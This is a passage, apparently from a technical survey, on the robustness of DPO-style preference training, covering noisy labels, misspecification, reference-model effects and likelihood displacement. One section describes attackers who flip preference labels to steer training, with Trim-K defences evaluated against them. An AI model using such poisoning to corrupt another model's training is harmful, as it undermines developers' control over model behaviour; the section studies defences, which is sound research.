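$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If ε equals the true flip rate, the average of this loss over random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. In the example, the learned preference becomes (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, the correct value. But the gradient weight is now DPO's weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε), so it never reaches zero. If the labels are unanimous and ε is above zero, the expected loss falls without limit as the margin grows.

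The margins that minimise each expected loss for a single pair make the conflict plain. Both cDPO and rDPO use ε = 0.2 throughout.

| Loss | True preference 0.9, no flips | True preference 0.9, 20% flips | Labels always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.20 | 1.05 | infinite |
| IPO | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| cDPO | 1.05 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| rDPO | infinite | 2.20 | infinite |

rDPO is the right correction when labels are flipped at random at a known rate, but it is a bad choice for clean labels that a rule produced. Overestimating the flip rate ε is also dangerous, as the rDPO entry without flips shows.

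Chowdhury and colleagues also bound how far the trained policy's average reward can fall short of the optimum. The bound shrinks as the number of pairs grows, and noise multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2ε). Noisy data therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to match the accuracy of clean data, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times at 40%. This result requires random flips at a known rate, training answers that cover the relevant features well, and a log-linear policy, in which each answer's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. For neural networks, their bound on parameter error contains a term that more data does not remove.

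The experimental results match the calculation. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively and reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. cDPO and IPO both solve the problem of unanimous labels, but they did worse than plain DPO when labels were flipped. On HH-RLHF, where the true flip rate is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues set ε to 0.1, and the gap between methods was smaller. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

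### Giving suspect pairs less weight

Other methods try to find the bad labels during training. DPO's gradient weight does not help with this, because it is largest for pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to the label.

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, limits this weight and alternates training with deleting the pairs that have the highest loss. The limit depends on a constant α. With α = 10, the weight peaks at 1 and falls to 0.33 for pairs whose label strongly contradicts the policy. Reversing 40% of the labels lowered ROPO's win rate by at most 4% in tests with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The paper proves that the alternation converges, but convergence doesn't ensure that the deleted pairs are the mislabelled ones. Mislabelled pairs are hard to identify by their plain DPO loss. For example, if people prefer the better answer 60% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped,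 a flipped pair is sure to have a higher loss than a clean one only once the policy is within 4 percentage points of its final preferences.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, start from distributionally robust optimisation, which normally means training for the least favourable data distribution within a set distance of the observed one. They interpret DPO's KL penalty as such a distance, measured from an unreliable reference model. A worse reference model calls for a larger search radius and so a smaller β. In their film-review test, a β of 0.01 beat 0.1 when the reference model had learned only from low-quality text. A smaller β did not make up for flipped labels, so they added a second layer, called Dr. DPO:

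$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\log\sigma(m_\theta)}{\beta'}\right)\right]$$

A smaller β′ makes the method downweight high-loss pairs more strongly, and very large values recover DPO. With β′ = 1, the loss multiplies each pair's usual gradient by σ(m), up to a common factor, so a pair with a margin of 2 gets a factor of 0.88 and one with a margin of −2 gets 0.12. Despite its name, the method favours pairs that the policy already fits, whereas ordinary distributionally robust training would emphasise the pairs with the highest loss.

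ROPO and Dr. DPO both give high-loss pairs less influence, which is sensible if a high loss usually means a wrong label. In robustness data, a high loss may instead mean that the model has not yet learned to handle a perturbation, and such a pair may be the one the model most needs to train on.

Fujisawa and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a flipped label's influence on training should vanish as the policy becomes certain that the label is wrong. They prove that DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO all fail to meet it. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, meets it by multiplying the DPO gradient by a power of σ(m), which also reduces the weight of correctly labelled pairs that the policy strongly misranks.

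DPO-PRO, from Kim and colleagues, does assume the worst about each label. It starts from a soft label q, such as the share of annotators who chose an answer, and lets an imagined adversary replace it with any p that satisfies

$$(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$$

where ρ sets the adversary's reach. The worst p has a simple formula, $q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ cut off at 0 and 1, with the sign that raises the loss. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer "good" and ρ is 0.1. For a policy that agrees with them, the worst label is 0.56, and the best margin drops from 0.85 to 0.22. At 90% agreement the reduction is milder, from 2.20 to 1.42. The method therefore discourages confidence mainly where people disagree.

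When q is 0 or 1, the adversary cannot change it, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Preference pairs built by a rule have such labels, so DPO-PRO adds nothing unless developers first smooth them. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing them with a small ε.

### Flips chosen by an attacker

Random flips partly cancel one another, but an attacker can choose the flips that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes a log-linear policy and a known upper limit K on the number of flips. Let v be the difference between the features of the two answers, and m the implicit reward margin between them. A correctly labelled pair contributes −βσ(−m)v to the gradient, and flipping its label changes this to +βσ(m)v. Because σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1, a flip shifts the gradient by βv whatever the policy's current parameters are.

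A defender can therefore compute every pair's potential damage before training, without knowing which labels are wrong. Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the largest potential damage, and Soft-Trim-K keeps them at reduced weight. For Trim-K, the flipped labels that remain can shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K), where N is the number of pairs and δ is the largest potential damage among the remaining pairs. Deleting good pairs adds further error. If training stays within a bounded region, the parameters stay within a fixed distance of those that clean training would give, however long training runs. The guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than K labels.

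Yang, Xu and Lai tested this on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, using fixed sentence embeddings as features, and flipped 30% of the labels. When the attack flipped the highest-impact pairs, the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels was 0.155 with DPO, 0.064 with Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 with Trim-K. This test strongly favours Trim-K, which deletes the same pairs that the attack flips. Trimming helped much less against an attack that steered the policy towards a chosen target. With an added penalty for moving away from the reference parameters, the divergence was 0.130 with DPO and 0.118 with Trim-K.

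### Correct labels and altered prompts

"Robust DPO" in a paper's title most likely refers to tolerance of bad labels, which does not imply robustness to altered prompts. The guarantees for rDPO and Trim-K compare training on corrupted labels with training on correct labels for the same prompts. Even Trim-K's worst case covers only sets of flipped labels. Kim and colleagues deliberately do not let the adversary change prompts, because they regard prompts and answers as the reliable part of the data.

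Even if rDPO fully corrects for the flipped labels, it only produces the policy that DPO would have learned from correct labels. That policy can still fail on misspelled questions that are missing from the data.

Some papers use "robust" differently. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) is about robustness across groups, and Kim and colleagues describe earlier methods that guard against shifts in the joint distribution of prompts, answers and labels. Whether such methods address perturbed prompts depends on how they measure distance between distributions. If they use the KL divergence from the training data, the adversary can only change how often existing examples occur, so a misspelled question that is missing from the data has probability zero under every distribution the adversary may choose.

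## What DPO assumes about the model, the reference and the data

Even with correct preference labels, DPO can miss the policy that RLHF aims for, because the network may be unable to represent that policy or the data may compare too few answers. DPO also scores each answer by how much its probability has changed relative to the reference model. If the reference is poor, a bad answer can therefore remain the most likely one even when training reaches its optimum.

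### When the network cannot express the true reward

Every policy has an implicit reward, so a network that can represent only some policies can express only some reward functions. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that with unlimited Bradley-Terry data DPO solves

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x,y,y')\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,P_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

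Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards that the network can express, $n$ is the number of comparisons of a pair in the data, $P^*$ is the true preference probability and $P_r$ is the probability implied by the reward $r$. This follows because the expected loss on a pair equals this divergence plus the entropy of the true labels, which training cannot change.

If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, all the divergences can be zero at once and the counts do not matter. If it is not, the model is misspecified. A better fit on some pairs then means a worse fit on others, and the counts determine the trade-off.

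Gopalan and colleagues' example has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each answer starts at one third. People rank the answers B, A, C, but C's probability under this model is always between those of A and B.

The margin of A over C is βθ and should be 1. The margin of A over B is 2βθ and should be −1. The margin of B over C is −βθ and should be 2. Comparisons of A with C therefore push θ up, while the other two kinds push it down. The table gives the exact minimisers for β = 1 and the best RLHF could do with the same one-parameter model and the true reward.

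| Method and data | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, 80% A against C, 10% each of the others | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 1.91 |
| DPO, almost only A against C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |

In the last two rows, DPO makes A likelier than B, although people prefer B, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained model. The labels are clean, the data are unlimited and the optimisation is exact. The imbalance needn't be extreme either. If the other two comparisons are equally common, a 65% share for A against C is enough to reverse the order. (Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis relies on an approximation that is accurate for large β, but in this example the threshold is the same for every β.)

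RLHF cannot lower the average reward in this way if its reward model is accurate. The KL penalty is zero at the reference, so any policy that scores higher than the reference on the RLHF objective must raise the average reward by more than its KL penalty.

The example also qualifies Song and colleagues' result that global coverage is sufficient for DPO. The reference model gives every answer a probability of one third, so no policy can make an answer more than three times as likely, and the coverage condition holds. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that coverage is not sufficient, but the two results are compatible. Song and colleagues assume that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's answers, and the one-parameter model cannot achieve that.

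The same trade-off can arise between prompts. If a model cannot fit both the clean and misspelled versions of its training questions, and clean pairs outnumber misspelled ones by 20 to 1, errors on the clean pairs count 20 times as much. Misspelled questions missing from the data have zero weight.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, gives the loss some extra freedom during training. Each answer in the data gets an auxiliary number δ, and the margin becomes

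$$m_\theta+\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l)$$

Without a restriction, these numbers could explain all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. Gopalan and colleagues therefore allow only reward changes that would not affect RLHF. Near the reference model, the direction in which RLHF moves depends on the reward only through its average product with the gradient of the log-probability, so they require that

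$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

In the example, the gradients for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires A and B to have the same δ. The auxiliary numbers can then raise A and B together relative to C. With βθ = −0.5 and a raise of 1.5, the three margins are −1, 1 and 2, all correct. The solution no longer depends on how often each pair occurs, provided the data include at least two of the three comparisons.

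At β = 1, this gives B a probability of 0.51 and yields an average reward of 2.20, which is higher than DPO's under any mix in the table but lower than RLHF's 2.42. AuxDPO is guaranteed to match RLHF for large β. At β = 10 the two nearly agree, with θ at −0.050 and −0.053.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general collection of chat preferences, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Before this training, the model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%, a smaller gap. The researchers also measured how often three models gave the better of two answers a higher score. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, test and training data, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one.

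These gains are weaker evidence for the diagnosis than the three-answer example. A network with billions of parameters can usually fit every pair in a dataset of this size, and then only δ = 0 satisfies the condition exactly on the training answers. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty and keep δ from shrinking to zero, so the auxiliary numbers may help in some other way, such as by absorbing noisy labels. AuxDPO also did clearly better than DPO in an experiment that trained only a few parameters. That result is more relevant because a restricted model is more likely to be misspecified.

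### A reference model that favours the wrong answer

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the reference model. They claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the dispreferred one in every pair.

Write $d$ for the log of the preferred answer's probability divided by the dispreferred answer's. The formula for the optimal policy gives

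$$d_{\pi^*}=d_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Yang and colleagues' condition is that this quantity is positive for every pair. Suppose the reference log-ratio is −3, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5. The optimum is then −3 + 1/0.5 = −1. The reference model makes the dispreferred answer 20 times as likely as the preferred one, and RLHF reduces this to 2.7 times. If these are the only two answers, the probability of the preferred one rises from 5% to 27%, but the model still usually gives the dispreferred one.

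Under the idealised premises, DPO's minimiser is the RLHF optimum whatever the sign of its log-ratio, contrary to the claim that DPO would have a different optimum here. With a reward gap of 1, people choose the preferred answer 73% of the time, and the expected DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1. At β = 0.5, reaching that margin requires the log-ratio to rise by 2, from −3 to −1, where the expected loss is 0.582. Raising the log-ratio further to 0, where the two answers are equally likely, would increase the loss to 0.605.

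The error is in the proof that the condition is necessary. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, raise the log-ratio a little and show that the loss falls. But they count only the labels on which the preferred answer won, and in the example 27% of the labels go the other way. If the labels were unanimous, raising the log-ratio would always lower the loss, whether or not the pair met their condition. Elsewhere in their appendix, when they compare DPO with their own method, they put DPO's optimum at the reference log-ratio plus the reward gap divided by β, which is also the RLHF optimum.

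The valid part of the claim is a warning, similar to that of Wills and colleagues, that a policy can favour the worse answer even when it has a positive margin, and even when it has the optimal RLHF probabilities. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also produce such a policy. They regard this as a legitimate result of RLHF's KL penalty, but DPO's derivation includes the same penalty.

Training can also slow down before the order of the two answers changes. In the example, the gradient weight is still 0.18 when the answers become equally likely, so training continues if the labels favour going further. Real log-ratios are often much larger. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of chat preferences, Yang and colleagues found that the log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47, while the reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.2 at β = 0.1. A pair whose log-ratio starts at −47 needs a margin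 of 4.7 to reach equality, and by then its gradient weight is 0.009.

They report that 45.5% of the pairs violated their condition. This figure is hard to interpret because the log-probability of an answer falls with every token. If the preferred answer is much longer than the rejected one, the log-ratio will usually be negative even when the reference model is well trained. Many of the violations may therefore reflect length more than quality.

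### Constrained preference optimisation

Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds γ times the average log-ratio of the training pairs to the RLHF objective, where the constant γ sets the strength of the push towards the preferred answers. After an approximation, this becomes a DPO loss with an offset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(m_\theta-\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

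With an offset of 0.5, the best margin in the example rises from 1 to 1.5 and the optimal log-ratio rises from −1 to 0. If the two answers have reference probabilities of 0.047 and 0.953, any γ above 0.023 makes the preferred answer more likely than the other. CPO therefore has a different optimum from ordinary RLHF by design, and the resulting model is somewhat less close to the reference model.

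The offset is harder to interpret for long answers. An answer of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has 1/π of about 38,000. With γ = 0.25, the value Yang and colleagues used, the offset would be over 9,000. Taken literally, the formula would keep the gradient weight at 1 throughout training, so nothing in the loss would limit how far the model moves from the reference.

In the main test, CPO scored slightly higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model. After correcting for answer length, CPO's win rate was 26.6% and DPO's was 25.1%. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%.

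The differences were much larger when Yang and colleagues damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. Starting from these damaged models, DPO scored between 15% and 17% on AlpacaEval 2. CPO scored between 24% and 28%, down from 34% with the undamaged model under the same judge. The experiment supports the practical warning that a bad reference model hurts DPO, but it does not show that DPO and RLHF have different optima, because it did not include RLHF runs from the damaged models.

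Robustness training will probably produce many such pairs. Irpan and colleagues use the model's own answer to the perturbed prompt as the dispreferred answer, so the reference model will often assign it a higher probability than the preferred answer. If 54 starts out 20 times as likely as 40, a successful DPO update may still leave 54 more likely.

### Answers that no pair contains

Offline training uses a fixed set of pairs, so it does not directly control answers outside that set. Song and colleagues show that this remains a problem even if the implicit reward is accurate on all the answers the reference model produces.

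Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. The first two both have a reward of 0, so the optimal policy is the reference model. Let β be 0.1, and suppose the learned implicit reward is 0.05 too low for both answers. The policy then multiplies each probability by exp(−0.05/0.1), or 0.61, which leaves 0.30 for each. The remaining 0.39 goes to the third answer. The margin between the first two answers is still 0, so the DPO loss is at its minimum.

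The KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because the policy now often gives an answer that the reference model never gives. Song and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever global coverage fails, and that its score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity. A softmax network never assigns any text a probability of exactly zero, but if the third answer has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, the divergence is still large, at about 7.5 instead of 0.

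They credit Xu and colleagues (2024) with an earlier example, in which DPO chooses an answer that RLHF would never give. That example assumes deterministic preferences and allows arbitrarily large reward errors, while theirs needs neither. Gopalan and colleagues raise a fair objection to Song and colleagues' argument: DPO may not return a bad policy just because it is consistent with the data. The network and the optimiser, which the proof leaves out, determine where the missing probability goes.

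RLHF has more protection because it samples from the policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to the third answer as soon as the policy starts to give it. If the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R, the divergence of the optimal RLHF policy from the reference model is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues therefore need coverage only for policies within that distance. This condition can still be demanding, because a policy with a small divergence can make rare answers many times more likely. The reward model may also be wrong about an unseen answer, but only by a limited amount.

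The hybrid method HyPO adds this protection to DPO. It keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and penalises the KL divergence on fresh answers from the policy, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09.

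The penalty needs only prompts, so developers could also compute it on misspelled questions without collecting new preferences. That would keep the policy close to the reference model on those questions, but it would also preserve any mistakes the reference model makes on them.

Shared parameters can also change unseen answers for the better. In an example from Song and colleagues, three answers, here called P, Q and R, have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and each answer's logit is a weighted sum of its features. All three answers start with a probability of one third. Suppose the data compare only Q with R, the reward gap between them is 1 and β is 1. The DPO minimiser then gives P a probability of 0.67, although P appears in no comparison. Q falls to 0.24 even though it is the preferred answer, which is an instance of likelihood displacement. DPO has extrapolated correctly if P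 is the best answer, but if P is harmful, the same data and loss have doubled the probability of harm.

### How well the implicit reward generalises

One way to study extrapolation is to count how often the implicit reward ranks the better of two new answers higher. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares it with ordinary reward models trained on the same pairs, using three networks with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out examples from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the ordinary model ahead in 52% of runs. On other datasets, the ordinary model was ahead in over 90% of runs, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 at worst.

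They also tested a change in prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward again did worse. This is the closest of their tests to the problem of perturbed prompts, but it used a single small model, and a news article differs from a Reddit post far more than a question differs from its misspelled copy.

The implicit reward model, the weaker of the two, also improved the policy less when used for training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO in which a reward model labelled the policy's new answers. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with an ordinary reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

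Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the gap to what each reward is computed from. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. The implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens. Different wordings compete for probability, so making one more likely can make another less likely, even if they mean the same thing.

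They demonstrated this with statements that a model had to agree or disagree with. In the training data, agreement was always the preferred response, and agreement and disagreement each had four fixed wordings. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary models were right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the implicit models rank the paraphrases the wrong way round.

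The implicit reward's weakness out of distribution is specific to changes of wording. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on chat preferences. Ordinary reward models were usually better than the implicit reward when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, but the implicit reward did as well or better on mathematics and code. Calling the implicit reward worse out of distribution is therefore too broad, even though it fits most of Lin and colleagues' results.

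A good ranking does not guarantee good answers either. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit every point once. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid cycle in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model generated no valid cycles. This is again because DPO works with relative probabilities. A margin of 1 at β = 0.5 requires the odds of the right answer against the wrong one to grow by a factor of only 7.4, which makes little difference if the right answer starts with a probability of one in a million.

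### Misspelled questions outside the training data

Razin and colleagues' paraphrases changed the answers, whereas a typo in the prompt leaves the right answer as it was. Their analysis of a single training step can be adapted to this case. Suppose that 40 and 54 are single tokens and that training changes only the network's last layer, which turns an internal vector $h$ into logits. One DPO step on the clean train question $x$, with 40 preferred to 54, changes the margin on the misspelled question $\bar{x}$ by

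$$\Delta m(\bar{x})=2\,\eta\,\beta^2\,w\,\langle h_x,\,h_{\bar{x}}\rangle$$

where η is the step size, $w$ is the gradient weight and the angle brackets denote the inner product of the two vectors. For the clean question itself, the inner product is that of $h_x$ with itself. The improvement therefore carries over to the extent that the network represents the two questions alike. If the inner product is 90% as large, the misspelled question gets 90% of the gain. If it is zero, nothing carries over, and if it is negative the margin falls.

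Typos that break familiar words into rare fragments could well make the two vectors less similar. Training a whole network also changes the vectors, which this formula leaves out. The DPO loss on clean questions sets no minimum for the vectors' similarity.

Even a 90% transfer may not be enough to make 40 more likely than 54 on the misspelled question, because the reference may favour 54 more strongly there. Suppose the reference log-ratio of 40 to 54 is −1 on the clean question and −3 on the misspelled one, with β at 0.5. Training on the clean question until its margin is 1 raises its log-ratio by 2, to 1, which makes 40 2.7 times as likely as 54. On the misspelled question, the log-ratio rises by 1.8, to −1.2, so 54 is still 3.3 times as likely as 40.

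## Why DPO fixes relative rather than absolute probabilities

Training on the clean train question raises the odds of the answer 40 over the answer 54, but those odds do not determine how often the model gives either answer. In the example with "good", "bad" and "other", the RLHF optimum gives the three answers probabilities of 0.65, 0.13 and 0.22. Another policy gives them probabilities of 0.05, about 0.01 and 0.94. Both policies make "good" about five times as likely as "bad", so they have the same DPO loss if the data compare only those two answers, even though the first policy gives the good answer 13 times as often.

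The loss on this pair fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities, so "good" can have any probability up to 0.83, and "other" has the remaining probability. Under the second policy, the implicit rewards of "good" and "bad" are −0.69 and −1.69, which still differ by 1. The RLHF objective does distinguish the two policies. The optimum scores 0.41 and the second policy scores −0.19, which is worse than the reference model's 0.2. Real data also leave almost all possible answers uncompared, so the absolute probabilities remain undetermined.

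Equal losses do not mean that training will reach the bad policy. If training adjusts the three logits separately, "good" gains probability until the margin reaches 1. Starting from the reference model, the three answers end with probabilities of 0.47, 0.10 and 0.43. "Good" can lose probability only if the answers share parameters, as they do in every language model.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

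In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. Several groups had reported the effect earlier that year, including Pal and colleagues, whose paper *Smaug* (2024) linked it to pairs with a small edit distance, where a few edits turn one answer into the other. Displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

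"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" shows that DPO can make the preferred response less likely even in a very simple setting, where a model is trained on a single prompt and must agree or disagree with a statement in one token. With OLMo-1B and "No" preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more likely. With Llama-3-8B and "Yes" preferred to "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability moved mainly to variants such as a lower-case "yes". With "Sure" preferred to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

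Other researchers had attributed the effect to long answers, conflicts between training examples or the fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. None of these is necessary for it, because it appeared in training on one prompt with one-token answers, and in models without that fine-tuning. IPO produced it as well.

The cause lies in how a network computes logits. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the internal vector $h$ that the network computes from the text so far. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_w-W_l$, the preferred token's output vector minus the dispreferred token's. The logit of any token $z$ therefore changes in proportion to

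$$\langle W_z,\;W_w-W_l\rangle$$

and the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point along this difference, whatever they mean.

Suppose that the vectors have a single coordinate measuring negativity, with values of 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", and that the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", training has to lower $h$, which also raises the logit of "Yes". Once $h$ has fallen by 2, the margin at β = 0.5 is 1, as intended, but the probability of "No" has fallen from 0.85 to 0.13. The probability of "Never" has fallen from 0.05 to 0.001, and that of "Yes" has risen from 0.10 to 0.86.

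### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested a realistic use of DPO, in which a developer wants a fairly safe model to refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers each from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and when both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

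The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and it fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training had no competing aim, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop.

In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so most of the training contrasted one refusal with another, much like "No" with "Never". Pairs of compliant answers were harmful too, since training on either kind of pair alone reduced refusals about as much as training on the full dataset.

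### Which pairs cause displacement

For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from a simplified model that treats the internal vectors as directly trainable. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the internal vectors from which the network predicts the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same for the dispreferred one. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

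$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score should mean more displacement. To check this, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took a group of 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The groups' scores and probability losses followed exactly the same order, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers became more likely. Pal and colleagues' edit distance did not predict the losses.

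The score partly measures length. Over 99% of the inner products between internal vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B on this dataset, so a long dispreferred answer adds many positive terms to the score. The researchers therefore filtered with a length-corrected version. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest corrected scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

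Edit distance may still matter in some datasets, because the DPO loss does not depend on the probability of an opening that both answers share. Compare "The average speed is 40" with "The average speed is 54". Both log-probabilities contain the same terms for "The average speed is", and these cancel in the margin. If the probability of that opening fell from 0.5 to 0.05 and nothing else changed, the preferred answer would become ten times less likely but the loss would stay the same. Robustness pairs often share an opening in this way, since a model's answers to the clean and perturbed versions of a question may differ only in the final number.

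More recent work describes how the same problem develops during training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes between a fall in the probability of both answers, a concentration of probability on outputs the model already favours, and a severe further suppression of outputs that were already unlikely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to fix the problem by replacing the KL divergence, which penalises departures from the reference model, with other measures. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference signal, which is consistent with the refusal experiment.

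### Penalties that hold probability in place

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP), which subtracts a penalty from the margin when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$m_\theta-\beta\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the policy that gives "good" 0.05, the penalty at λ = 1 lowers the effective margin from 1 to 0.31, so the loss rises. The RLHF optimum incurs no penalty, and neither does a policy that keeps "good" at its original 0.20 and reduces "bad" to 0.04, which leaves 0.76 for "other". DPOP stops the preferred answer's probability from falling but does not determine how far it should rise.

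*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the normalising constant that cancels in DPO's derivation. A softmax policy always sums to 1 regardless, but the DPO loss has no term that fixes the total probability of the preferred and rejected answers. This accurately describes why that total can change, but explaining why training makes preferred answers less likely requires the geometry of the output vectors.

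Their method, N-DPO, averages each answer's log-probability over its tokens and adds a penalty for changing the pair's total:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar\pi(y\mid x)$ is $\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If the three example answers are single tokens, the reference total for "good" and "bad" is 0.5. Without the factor λ, the penalty is 4.5 for the displaced policy and 0.2 for the RLHF optimum. The combined loss is lowest when "good" has probability 0.42, "bad" 0.08 and "other" 0.50. N-DPO therefore prevents the collapse of "good", but it also stops "good" from reaching the 0.65 that RLHF would give it, because it keeps "other" at its original 0.50.

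The penalty only weakly constrains the probability of a long answer. If the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a hundred-token answer falls from 0.90 to 0.89, the penalty barely changes, but the probability of the whole answer falls by about two thirds.

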